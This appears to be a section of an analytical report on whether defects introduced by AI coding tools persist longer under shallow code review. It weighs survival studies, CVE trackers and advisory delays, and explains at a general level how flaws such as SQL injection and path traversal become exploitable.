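Projects that review AI-written changes shallowly probably accumulate more defects. This may be because more defects escape review or because the ones that escape stay in the code longer. *AI Code in the Wild* claims that AI-introduced defects "persist longer" under shallow review, but nobody has shown this, and most of the available evidence is about how many defects get in.

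The closest comparisons track lines of code rather than defects, and they find no consistent difference in how quickly projects replace AI-written and human-written lines. In one large study, projects that merged more pull requests without review replaced AI-written lines slightly sooner, relative to human-written ones. This result doesn't fit the idea that AI-written code lasts longer in projects that review less.

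### Escape and lifetime

Suppose the proposed changes to a project contain r new defects a month, and reviewers catch a share d of them. The remaining r(1 − d) defects reach the main code. Each month, developers remove a fraction λ (lambda) of the defects in the code, by fixing them or by deleting the code around them. If the code contains N defects, λN of them disappear each month. The total stops changing once as many defects arrive as disappear, which gives:

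N = r(1 − d) / λ

A defect that reaches the main code lasts 1/λ months on average. The catch rate d affects how many defects get in, but not how long they stay.

Suppose a project has 100 new defects a month and a monthly removal rate of 0.1, so the average defect lasts ten months. If reviewers catch 60% of defects, 40 escape each month and the code settles at 400 live defects. If a heavier workload cuts the catch rate to 30%, 70 escape each month and the total gradually rises to 700, reaching a little over 600 after a year. Each defect still lasts ten months on average, but someone who counted defects before and after the change might conclude that they were persisting longer.

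Shallow review could also lower the removal rate. A reviewer who studies the code around a change may notice an older defect there, and a team that understands its code can probably diagnose a failure faster. The comprehension debt that Agarwal and colleagues describe would slow removal in this way. If the removal rate in the example also fell to 0.08, the project would end up with 875 live defects instead of 700. Only this last increase would come from defects surviving longer.

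Deep review can even raise the average lifetime while making the code safer, because the defects that escape it tend to be the subtle, long-lived ones. Suppose that half of the 100 monthly defects are conspicuous and last five months on average once merged, and that the other half are subtle and last 20 months:

| | Shallow review | Deep review |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous defects caught | 50% | 90% |
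| Subtle defects caught | 10% | 30% |
| Defects that escape each month | 70 | 40 |
| Live defects | 1,025 | 725 |
| Average lifetime after merging | 14.6 months | 18.1 months |

The project with deep review has 300 fewer defects in its code, but its defects last three and a half months longer on average.

### Warnings that remain in AI-written code

Liu and colleagues have the largest dataset on what happens to AI-introduced defects. In the 302,579 AI-attributed commits they studied, static analysis tools reported 484,366 new warnings. Of these, 89.3% were for "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain. Another 6.0% were for errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were for security issues. They then ran the same tools on the latest version of each project and looked for the same warning in similar surrounding code. They could track 464,900 warnings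 this way, and 22.7% of those remained.

Individual defects lasted anywhere from a few hours to more than a year. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code added a passage that silently ignored every error, and the project fixed it within hours. In firecrawl, which collects data from websites, Devin used a variable, `cache`, that the function had never defined, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed the mistake 42 days later. An SQL injection flaw that Copilot added to Microsoft's data-formulator lasted several weeks. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever for a server that doesn't answer. The defect was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked in 2026.

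The survival rate barely depends on a warning's age:

| Time since the commit | Warnings followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

This pattern doesn't fit a constant removal rate, which the formula above assumes. If only 21.3% of the newest warnings remain and projects remove warnings at a constant rate, fewer than one in 100,000 should last nine months, but more than one in five did. Perhaps developers remove most warnings almost immediately and rarely return to the rest. The groups may also differ in other ways, since tools and projects changed over the period.

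Part of the early loss may be due to how Liu and colleagues collected commits. They searched every branch of each project, including branches that may never have reached the main code. If a developer abandoned a branch, or fixed a fault before merging because a reviewer had caught it, the warning would be missing from the latest version and count as removed. Liu and colleagues don't describe excluding such cases, so the 22.7% may include defects that never reached the main code as well as defects that were merged and later disappeared.

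Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand. They judged 85.9% to be real problems and found the automatic label of "surviving" or "not surviving" correct for 84.8%. The published scores imply that 48 of the 99 had survived, about twice the overall rate, probably because a few enormous commits dominate the full set but not the sample. The average commit with any warnings had more than 17. The scores also imply that the method wrongly labelled 6 of the 51 removed warnings as surviving and missed 9 of the 48 survivors. With those error rates, the correction used earlier for AI-written files would lower the overall figure from 22.7% to about 16%. A sample of 99 is too small for a firm estimate, but it shows that the published figure is approximate.

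The number of surviving warnings grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Liu and colleagues rightly present this as a growing debt, but it doesn't show that defects were lasting longer. More than half of the warnings they followed came from the last three months, so a rapid rise in AI-written commits could produce the same growth even if defects lasted no longer than before.

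The study didn't follow warnings from human-written commits or measure how closely anyone reviewed the AI-written ones, so it can't show whether 22.7% is high or whether deeper review would have changed it. Since most of the warnings concern code smells, the figure is also weak evidence about vulnerabilities. AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

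### How survival analysis works

A study of how long defects survive has to include those still in the code when the study ends, even though nobody knows how long they will last. Survival analysis does this by counting each defect for as long as researchers could observe it.

Survival analysis estimates how many defects last two months by multiplying the survival rates for each month. Suppose a study follows ten defects, and developers fix two of them in their first month. Three of the other eight entered the code only a month before the study ended, so their second month wasn't observed. Developers fix one of the remaining five in its second month. The survival rate is 8 in 10 for the first month and 4 in 5 for the second, so the estimate for two months is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Seven of the ten defects are still in the code when the study ends, but two-month survival isn't 70%, because three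 of those seven have been there for only one month.

Researchers usually compare two groups by estimating a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which an event happens among the cases that haven't yet had it. If developers replace 2 of every 1,000 surviving AI-written lines in a day, and 1 of every 1,000 surviving human-written lines, the hazard ratio is 2. The usual method, Cox regression, averages this ratio over the study period. It can adjust for differences such as the type of file, and compare AI-written lines only with human-written lines in the same project. Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the study hasn't established a difference.

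A ratio above 1 means that the event happens sooner in AI-written code. That is good if the event is the removal of a vulnerability, but bad if it is the replacement of a line, because developers then have to rework the code sooner. The main studies that compare AI-written with human-written code measure the replacement of lines, and most lines contain no defect.

### How long AI-written lines last

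Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They counted a line as replaced when a later commit changed or deleted it. The hazard ratio for AI-written lines was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so they found no significant difference in how quickly AI-written and human-written lines were replaced. By the end of the period, 75.8% of AI-written lines and 65.6% of human-written lines were still in place, but the AI-written lines were newer on average and had had less time to change.

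The average also hides large differences between projects. In some, AI-written lines lasted much longer than human-written ones, and in others much less long.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the idea that AI-written code is "disposable", meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. In their main estimate, projects changed agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than people's (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.75 to 0.93). The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, which is almost no difference, and 0.65 after 90 days.

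That result depends on giving every pull request the same weight. When every line had the same weight, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. In the researchers' example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches, so 91% of the lines changed but only 1% of the pull requests did. Weighting pull requests equally gives a better picture of a typical change, while weighting lines equally gives a better picture of the bulk of the code.

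Lines written by Copilot and Codex lasted longer than human-written ones, with ratios of 0.75 and 0.69, while Devin's lasted about as long as human-written ones. Claude Code and Cursor had too few pull requests for a reliable estimate.

In November 2026 the same three researchers examined how much such results depend on method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same code in 88 ways. They varied, for example, how they followed a line that moved within a file and whether they counted lines or blocks of lines. Half of the analyses concerned Devin, and the other half concerned the four agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot and Codex:

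| Result compared with human-written code | Four supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted longer | 24 analyses | 1 analysis |
| No significant difference | 19 | 40 |
| Changed sooner | 1 | 3 |

The results for Devin depended most on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. One commit that reformats a project can change thousands of lines, so those lines are not independent evidence. Of the 22 analyses that compared code across all projects, 15 found that Devin's code changed sooner when the researchers ignored this dependence, but only three did when they accounted for it. A lack of statistical significance does not show that the groups are equal, however. Only 31 projects had both Devin's code and human-written code, so a comparison within projects could detect only differences of roughly threefold or more.

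A line of code may survive because it works, because nobody needs to change that part of the program, or because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it. A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is a clearer sign of trouble. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found reverts within 90 days of merging for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents didn't differ significantly from people. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some may have undone a different change to that file. People may also have given Codex easier tasks than Devin.

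### More bug fixes, but not clearly slower ones

In Xia and Miller's study, AI-written lines lasted about as long overall as human-written ones, but developers changed them more often to correct faults. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12), and most of those changes were ordinary bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

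These figures don't separate the number of defects from how long they last, because the rate at which developers fix bugs in a body of code depends on both how many it contains and how quickly they fix each one. The ratio would be about 1.5 if AI-written lines had about 1.5 times as many bugs and developers fixed every bug at the same speed, or if both kinds of code had equally many bugs but developers fixed those in AI-written lines about 1.5 times as fast. The first explanation is more likely, but neither implies that AI-introduced bugs last longer.

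Xia and Miller measured separately the security defects that enter the code and those that developers fix, which allows a rough estimate of how long the defects last. AI-written commits introduced serious security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line, and AI-written lines received security fixes at 1.20 times the human rate. If both figures described the same defects, developers would be fixing each AI-introduced defect at about 0.79 times the rate for human-introduced ones (1.20/1.51), so AI-introduced defects would last about a quarter longer.

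But the estimate is too uncertain to support the claim about persistence. The interval for security fixes runs from 0.82 to 1.75, which includes both no difference and rates above 1.51. Counting security warnings of every severity reverses the result, because AI-written commits introduced those at 1.14 times the human rate. AI-introduced defects would then disappear slightly sooner than human ones. Many static analysis warnings also don't correspond to real vulnerabilities, and a security fix can change lines that never triggered a warning.

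The result for corrective changes is also uncertain, because it depends on how researchers decide what a commit was for. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and got an overall hazard ratio of 0.92, which again was not significant. For corrective changes, the ratio was 0.68 when they classified commits mainly by keywords in the commit messages and 1.37 when AI models classified them, and neither result was significant.

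Keyword rules can misclassify commits because developers use the word "fix" loosely. In those data, the rules counted a commit whose message began "fix: update PHP SDK code style" as a bug fix, but it only restyled code, including 128 lines written by Devin. After correcting for classification errors, the researchers estimated that about one in four changes to merged code fixed a defect, for both agent-written and human-written code.

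Xia and Miller's classifier was probably better than the later study's keyword rules. It agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's labels on 100 commits, whereas the keyword rules agreed only moderately with human labels. The later study also used older data, from pull requests opened before August 2025. It therefore doesn't refute Xia and Miller's result, but a replication with two different classifiers would make their result more convincing.

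Other studies disagree about whether AI-written changes introduce more defects in the first place. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to introduce a bug, and sometimes less likely. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* examined more than 60 million bug-fixing commits and found that AI tools had made the previous change to the same file less often than their share of commits would predict.

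However, the census counted only bug fixes made by people. Xia and Miller found that AI tools made close to half of the bug-fixing changes to AI-written lines, so the census may have missed many AI-introduced bugs. The number missed is uncertain, because people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code in the older data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*.

### Projects that merge without review

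Xia and Miller also tested whether what happens to AI-written code depends on how often a project skips review. No other published study has come as close to testing the claim about persistence. They defined a project's no-review rate as the share of all its merged pull requests, AI-written or not, that received no code review.

For each of 177 projects, the study estimated a hazard ratio comparing how quickly the project replaced its AI-written and human-written lines. It then tested whether six project characteristics, including the no-review rate, predicted that ratio. Only the no-review rate had a significant effect of its own.

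Its multiplier of 1.75 compares a project that reviews no pull requests with one that reviews all of them. If AI-written and human-written lines last equally long in the project that reviews everything, the project that reviews nothing would replace its AI-written lines at 1.75 times the rate of its human-written ones. A project that leaves 30% of its pull requests unreviewed would have a ratio of AI to human replacement rates about 6% higher than one that leaves 20% unreviewed, because the multiplier for a difference of 10 percentage points is 1.75 to the power 0.1, or about 1.06.

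The effect could be almost zero, since the interval for the multiplier runs from 1.01 to 3.04, which means an increase of between 0.1% and 12% for each 10 points. All six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also chose the six after exploring the data, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. Together, the six predicted the ratio better than chance, so the finding is probably not due to chance alone, but it needs to be repeated on other projects.

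Xia and Miller see a broader pattern in which weaker engineering safeguards are associated with more maintenance of AI-written code. Their estimates for technical debt fit this pattern but aren't statistically significant. They write that limited testing is also associated with more maintenance, but in their table, projects that changed test files more often had higher maintenance ratios, with a multiplier of 1.90 (0.85 to 4.26). Although that estimate isn't significant either, it weakens the case for a general pattern.

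Even if the association with review is real, it doesn't show that vulnerabilities last longer. Xia and Miller counted the replacement of a line for any reason, including new features and reformatting, and didn't repeat the analysis for bug fixes or security fixes alone. If unreviewed projects replace AI-written lines sooner, any defects on those lines will tend to disappear sooner too. But the replaced lines may not be the faulty ones, so a vulnerability could survive while developers rewrite the code around it.

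The most natural explanation is that these projects make changes after merging that reviewers would otherwise have required before. For example, if no reviewer asks an agent to restructure a clumsy function, a developer might restructure it a month later. In the formula, more defects would escape, but the removal rate wouldn't fall.

Something other than review may also be the cause. Projects that skip review might use AI for experimental features, which change often, and write their more stable code by hand. Xia and Miller compared AI-written with human-written lines inside each project, which accounts for some projects rewriting all their code quickly. They adjusted for file type, but they couldn't fully adjust for differences in the work that each project gives to AI. They also acknowledge that they couldn't observe the quality of the reviews.

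*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined whether agent-authored pull requests later needed a fix. Those that did had spent less time in review and received less feedback, as one would expect if shallow review lets defects through, but the differences were negligible to small. Within the same project, the number of commits in a pull request was a much better predictor, and a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Some of the extra commits may have been responses to reviewers, so a difficult change could get plenty of review and still contain more defects.

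Counting later fixes also misses any defects that escaped review but that nobody has found. Careful teams may record more fixes than careless ones if they are better at finding defects both before and after merging.

### The time from flaw to fix

A vulnerability's lifetime is the time it takes someone to find it plus the time it then takes to fix it. Review before merging could affect both, since a team that never understood the code may take longer to find the flaw and to fix it.

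Good data exist on how long it takes to fix reported vulnerabilities, though not for AI-introduced ones in particular. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerabilities to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in Chrome, the median fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

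These times haven't risen, as they might have if AI-written code were already making vulnerabilities much harder to fix. This is weak evidence about AI-introduced defects, because many of the reports probably concern older code that people wrote. The Zero Day Initiative's deadline may also keep its median close to 120 days.

Many known defects also go unfixed for much longer than these medians suggest. *SoK* reports that developers fixed 71% of the reports from OSS-Fuzz, an automatic testing service for open-source software, within 90 days, compared with 26% of those from syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel. It concludes that a report's chance of leading to a fix seems to depend on how it reaches the people who own the code. A difference that large could easily hide any effect of the original review, unless researchers compare defects reported in the same way.

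Less is known about how long AI-introduced vulnerabilities go unnoticed. The most promising source is *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from Georgia Tech SSLab. By March 24, 2026, it had scanned 46,831 security advisories and found 78 CVEs in which an AI tool had introduced the vulnerable code. The tracker starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability, traces the faulty lines back to the commit that added them, and checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool. AI models then assess whether the earlier commit caused the vulnerability.

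This method identifies the commits that introduced and fixed each vulnerability, so their dates would show how long it stayed in the code, but the tracker doesn't appear to publish those lifetimes. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how long AI-introduced vulnerabilities last from merge to fix at different depths of review.

The average lifetime of those 78 vulnerabilities would not be enough to show how long AI-introduced flaws survive. The tracker's coverage begins in May 2025, so a flaw that an agent introduced that month could be among the 78 only if somebody found and fixed it within eleven months. A fair comparison would use human-introduced vulnerabilities from the same months and projects, and would need an estimate of how many flaws of each kind remain undiscovered.

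## Exposure to network attack and spread to other code

A defect that survives review can do more harm if attackers can reach it or if it also appears in other code. In *AI Code in the Wild*, vulnerabilities labelled as AI-introduced were somewhat more often open to attack over a network than those labelled as human-introduced, possibly because AI tools write more web code. Nobody has shown that shallow review leaves AI-introduced defects exposed for longer. Careful reviewers can keep a flaw from spreading beyond their own project, but they can't stop a model from writing the same flaw for someone else.

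### What makes a defect reachable

A remote attacker can exploit a defect only if all of these are true:

1. The component accepts input from a network.
2. The attacker's input reaches the faulty line.
3. No other control, such as a login check or a firewall, blocks the attack.
4. Somebody is running the software with the faulty feature switched on.

The vacation page described earlier puts an employee number from the web address into a database query, so an attacker's text can reach the faulty line. Nobody can open the page until the company installs it on a server. After that, a firewall that blocks outside connections would stop strangers on the internet from opening it, but not dishonest employees.

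Input can also arrive indirectly. Georgia Tech SSLab lists a critical vulnerability in Anchorr, a program that contains code written by Claude Code. The flaw let ordinary Discord users plant a script in a dropdown menu and extract all the program's secrets. To catch it, a reviewer reading the menu's code would have had to know that strangers could control some of the menu's text. Conversely, a flaw in networking code may not be exploitable over the network. One flaw on the same list, in the network encryption library wolfSSL, requires physical access to the device because the attacker has to disturb the chip while it computes.

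A defect may become reachable only after a second change. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes one pull request adding vulnerable code behind a feature flag (a setting that keeps new code switched off) and a later one switching it on. The first reviewer can correctly say that no user can reach the code, and the second may see only a changed setting. A study that attributed the missed defect to only one of these reviews would be incomplete.

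Static analysis warnings overstate how many defects attackers can reach. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched GitHub for one insecure way of building a file server in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. Static analysis flagged 8,397 files, and 4,489 of those ran automatically. The researchers then placed a file outside each server's public folder and tried to fetch it. They succeeded on 1,756 (39%) of the programs that ran.

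Some of the other programs may still have been vulnerable to an attack that the researchers didn't try. The test also showed that whether an attacker can reach a flaw depends on more than the faulty line. Some servers accepted the attack from another machine, while others accepted connections only from the computer they were running on.

### A table name in data-formulator

The SQL injection flaw that Copilot added to Microsoft's data-formulator shows how much a reviewer may have to trace. According to Liu and colleagues, Copilot's commit created an endpoint, a server address that other programs can send requests to. The endpoint took a database table name from the user, stored it in a variable called `source_name`, and pasted it into an SQL query.

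To judge the danger, a reviewer had to answer several questions:

- Does `source_name` come from the request, or does the program choose it?
- Does any code between the request and the query restrict the name, for example to a list of existing tables?
- What can the query's database connection read or change?
- Does the endpoint require a login, and does the server accept connections from other computers?

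A reviewer might be able to answer the first two questions from the changed lines. The answers to the others depend on how the project sets up its database and server, and on how people install the program.

The usual protection against SQL injection doesn't work for table names. Programs normally send values such as an employee number separately from the query, so the database never treats them as commands. A table name can't be sent separately because the database needs it to prepare the query. A reviewer who knows this might accept pasting the name into the query as unavoidable, but the program can do this safely if it first checks the name against a list of permitted tables or quotes it with a function made for names.

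The flaw stayed in the code for several weeks, until the maintainer restructured that part of the program. Liu and colleagues call it a potential injection and don't report whether anyone could attack a running copy. If a company hosted one copy for all its analysts, any of them might have been able to send it a malicious table name. A remote attacker would have needed another way to reach the program if it ran on an analyst's laptop that refused outside connections.

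### Network attacks in *AI Code in the Wild*

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each vulnerability a severity score out of 10. It also records an attack vector, which describes how close the attacker must be. A network vector means the attacker can be anywhere that can connect to the software, while a local one usually means the attacker already has access to the machine or must get a user to open something on it. *AI Code in the Wild* compares these ratings by the supposed author of the vulnerable code:

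| | Labelled AI-introduced | Labelled human-introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack vector | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Local attack vector | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Median severity | 7.00 | 7.10 |
| Mean severity | 6.77 | 6.69 |

The difference in severity was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Wang and colleagues call the difference in network vectors significant but don't describe a test. With more than 7,000 code changes in the sample, chance is probably not the main concern.

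A bigger problem is that the attack vector doesn't measure exposure over time. A flaw that stayed in a popular web server for three years would get the same rating as an identical flaw in a student project that ran for an afternoon. In the file-server study, the median severity was 9.1 out of 10, yet two maintainers replied that their code was only for development, and a third said the server was only for testing. Akhoundali and colleagues answer that an attacker can still reach a test server while it is running, which is true but leaves little time for an attack. The 86.8% figure therefore can't support the claim in Wang and colleagues' abstract that AI-introduced defects "remain exposed" when review is shallow.

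The type of software could explain the whole gap. Suppose that 95% of vulnerabilities in web code have a network vector, compared with 60% in other code, whether AI or a human wrote it. If web code accounted for 77% of the AI-labelled vulnerabilities and 59% of the human-labelled ones, the overall figures would be about 87% and 81%, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues found.

Those shares are invented, but a difference in that direction is plausible. Wang and colleagues found the highest AI share in TypeScript, which developers use heavily for web applications, and a low share in C, which is common in operating systems and devices. The classifier's error rate also seems to vary by language, which could produce such a difference by itself. A fair test would compare vulnerabilities within the same kind of component.

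Even taken at face value, the percentages imply that people introduced most of the remotely exploitable flaws. Wang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of all the vulnerabilities to people. If AI had introduced as much as 25%, people would still account for about 74% of the vulnerabilities with a network vector.

### Types of weakness that recur

Wang and colleagues also rank CWE types by the share of cases labelled as AI-introduced. CWE-1236 is first at 50.7%, followed by CWE-916 at 43.1%. They misname both. They call CWE-1236 "Use of Incorrectly Escaped Output", but MITRE, the organisation that runs CWE, defines it more narrowly as a problem with formulas in CSV files, which store tables as plain text. They call CWE-916 "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm", which is MITRE's name for CWE-327. CWE-916 covers scrambling stored passwords with a method that is too fast.

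In a CSV attack, an attacker types text that begins with an equals sign into a web form. The site later exports the text to a file, and a spreadsheet program may run it as a formula when an employee opens the file. The attack depends on the employee's action, and the damage occurs on the employee's computer. A fast password-hashing method makes passwords easier to guess, but usually only after attackers have stolen the stored hashes. Neither weakness by itself gives a remote attacker control of a server, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in network vectors.

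Among the top-ranked types of security flaw, Wang and colleagues classify about 63% as input validation and encoding, 21% as code quality and risky functions, and 10% as access control. They conclude that AI tools mostly reproduce insecure patterns and seldom make logic errors, such as leaving out a permission check.

Other evidence makes that doubtful. Models in the LSCBench tests did worst when the code had to withhold sensitive information. Of the ten most recent AI-linked vulnerabilities on SSLab's list, at least three let people bypass authentication or authorization. In one of them, OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, accepted Synology Chat messages from unapproved senders if the owner left the list of allowed senders empty.

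Ten recent cases, five of them from OpenClaw, are not a representative sample. But a classifier that judges code style may be poorly suited to flaws that consist of missing code. Hanqing Zhao, who works on SSLab's tracker, says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that when an agent builds something without authentication, it is a design flaw, "not a typo".

Path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to reach files outside the permitted folder, appears in several sources. It was the most common security warning in AI-written commits in Liu and colleagues' data, accounting for 8,677 of 22,687 cases (38%). The rule behind those warnings detects calls to the JavaScript functions `path.join` and `path.resolve`, and the insecure file server that Akhoundali and colleagues studied uses `path.join`. Many of the warnings probably concern paths that no attacker controls.

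### From merge to the last update

How long a defect stays in a project's code is different from how long it exposes users. Suppose an open-source library merges a flawed AI-written change:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The project merges the change |
| March 15 | It publishes a release containing the flaw |
| June 1 | A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately |
| June 11 | The project merges and releases a fix |
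| July 22 | A reviewed advisory appears and automatic alerts go out |
| August 5 | A company that uses the library installs the fix |

The flaw was in the project's code for 102 days. A company that installed the March release immediately and used the faulty feature was exposed for 143 days. The fix was public for the last 55 of those days, so an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Companies that skipped the March release and its successors were never exposed. Any company still running a flawed version with the feature in use remains exposed until it updates.

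The advisory is a public notice that lists the affected versions and usually the fix. GitHub's staff check advisories before adding them to the reviewed part of its database. Dependabot uses these reviewed advisories to warn projects about vulnerable packages they use. The staff check only the notice, which is separate from code review.

GitHub's review of advisories became much slower during 2026. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, analysed the 35,774 reviewed advisories that were in GitHub's database on September 23. For advisories that maintainers first published in their own repositories, the median wait for GitHub's review rose from 0.4 days among those that entered the database in January to 5.7 days in May, 29.3 in July and 41.4 in September. These figures omit advisories still awaiting review.

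The most likely reason is volume. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number, and says this wasn't enough to keep up. The rise doesn't necessarily mean code is getting worse. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny, and that the organisations assigning CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs.

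Even before the backlog, delays varied with the source of the advisory. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports the median time from the release of a fix to GitHub's review for advisories published after mid-2022. It was two days when the notice came from the project's own repository and 28 days when it came from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

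AI tools are helping to write more of the fixes, but that hasn't shortened the wait for GitHub to review advisories. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories that cited a commit crediting an AI tool, plus 21 that cited a commit adding instructions or settings for one. Together they made up 1.0% of advisories in 2025 and 4.1% in 2026. Those from a project's own repository waited a median of 7.4 days for review, compared with 5.3 days for similar advisories published in the same weeks. GitHub reviews advisories roughly in order of arrival, so writing a fix faster can get its advisory into the queue sooner but doesn't shorten the wait there.

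Attackers may need much less time than this. In July 2026, WordPress disclosed an SQL injection vulnerability in its core software that could let an attacker run code on a site without logging in. The security training organisation SANS (2026) recorded attempts against its decoy servers and reported that exploitation began shortly after the announcement. It told owners of vulnerable sites to assume that attackers had already broken in. WordPress is an unusually attractive target, so this case doesn't show how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw.

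Attackers may never exploit most flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Of the advisories with signs of AI involvement in the fix, 53% had high or critical severity, but the median estimated chance of exploitation was 0.35%. Two of the 369 available estimates exceeded 10%. Other advisories from the same months had nearly the same median.

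US policy now distinguishes severity from exposure. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, a 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA sets deadlines for fixing flaws based on four factors: public exposure, known exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and technical impact. Federal agencies have three days to fix flaws that rate worst on all four. An agency relying only on GitHub's alerts could miss that deadline by weeks unless GitHub prioritized such flaws.

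Review before merging mainly determines whether there is any period of exposure. It may also affect how soon the project finds and fixes the flaw, but it has little influence on GitHub's backlog or on when other companies install updates. A study comparing total exposure after shallow and careful reviews would have to measure these stages separately, because delays unrelated to review could otherwise hide any difference.

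### Counts of AI-linked CVEs

The best public count of vulnerabilities traced to AI tools comes from Vibe Security Radar, the SSLab tracker. Georgia Tech's article reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical and 25 high in severity. Of the 78 the tracker had found by March 24, 2026, 43 (55%) were critical or high. That share is close to the 50% among the advisories that Segal and colleagues used for comparison.

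The tracker scanned 46,831 advisories and found the 78 AI-linked cases. It can trace faulty code only when an advisory has a fix, and only 24% did, so these cases made up about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories it could trace. Zhao told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count is a lower bound because many projects remove the signs of AI use. He estimated that the real number is five to ten times higher.

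That estimate relies on projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and, according to Zhao, seems to be largely AI-written. SSLab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those advisories. Those 20 would be more than a quarter of the 74 confirmed cases, so OpenClaw strongly influences both the count and the estimate.

The monthly count rose quickly. SSLab found about 18 cases over seven months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that SSLab found six in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The March figure is about 14 times the monthly average for 2025.

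Part of this increase reflects the general surge in advisories. In the data from Segal and colleagues, no month of 2025 had more than 422 reviewed advisories, while March 2026 had at least 1,366. The remaining growth could come from more AI-written code, from more tools that sign their commits, or from researchers concentrating on a few AI-heavy projects. The tracker doesn't record how closely anyone reviewed the code, so we can't tell from the counts whether shallow review contributed.

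### Three ways a flaw spreads

A coding agent usually reads nearby files before it writes and follows their conventions. If a developer had asked an agent to add a second endpoint to data-formulator while the flawed one was still present, the agent might have built its query the same way, and a reviewer might have accepted it because it matched the existing code.

This seems likely, but none of the studies described here measures how often it happens. Akhoundali and colleagues found 36 projects with two vulnerable files each, which shows that a flaw can recur within a project but not why. Much of the code also predates coding agents.

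**The same flaw from the same model.** A model can write the same flaw for developers who have never seen each other's code. Akhoundali and colleagues asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Microsoft's Copilot, to write a simple file server, and then attacked the results:

| Request | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 |
| Now make that server secure | 42 of 80 |
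| Write a secure file server | 56 of 80 |

These chatbots are several generations old, and newer models may do better. The results still show how one flaw can appear in many projects without anyone copying it between them. Zhao sees this as an advantage for attackers, who can learn a mistake that one model often makes and then scan thousands of repositories for it. Wang and colleagues attribute near-identical insecure code in unrelated projects to shared models, but they don't count how often it recurs.

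People spread flawed code long before AI tools did. Akhoundali and colleagues traced the insecure file server to an example that someone posted on GitHub in 2010. The code later appeared in documentation for Mozilla's developer community, on a Stack Overflow page with more than 758,000 views, and in several programming courses. The chatbots probably learned it from sources like these.

The server appends the requested path to the path of its public folder. If the folder is `/home/myapp` and an attacker requests `/../../etc/passwd`, the double dots lead out of the folder, and the server returns a system file. Developers warned about this under the original example in 2012, 2014 and 2018. At least one person tested the code after a warning and declared it safe.

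The test was probably misleading, because web browsers and the common tool `curl` remove the double dots before they send a request, so the attack never reaches the server. An attacker can use a program that leaves them in. Running a change is part of a deep review, but here it would have wrongly reassured a reviewer who used an ordinary browser.

Copies are also hard to repair. The most popular affected project had more than 5,200 forks (separate copies of the whole repository), and the researchers think most of them are vulnerable too. They used GPT-4 to write fixes, and 1,600 passed their automatic checks. But they sent full details to only 464 projects, partly because many others were unpopular or abandoned. Of those 464, 63 (14%) fixed the flaw. Some maintainers took the reports for spam. Writing the fixes was easier than getting them adopted, because each project still needed someone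 to read and accept one.

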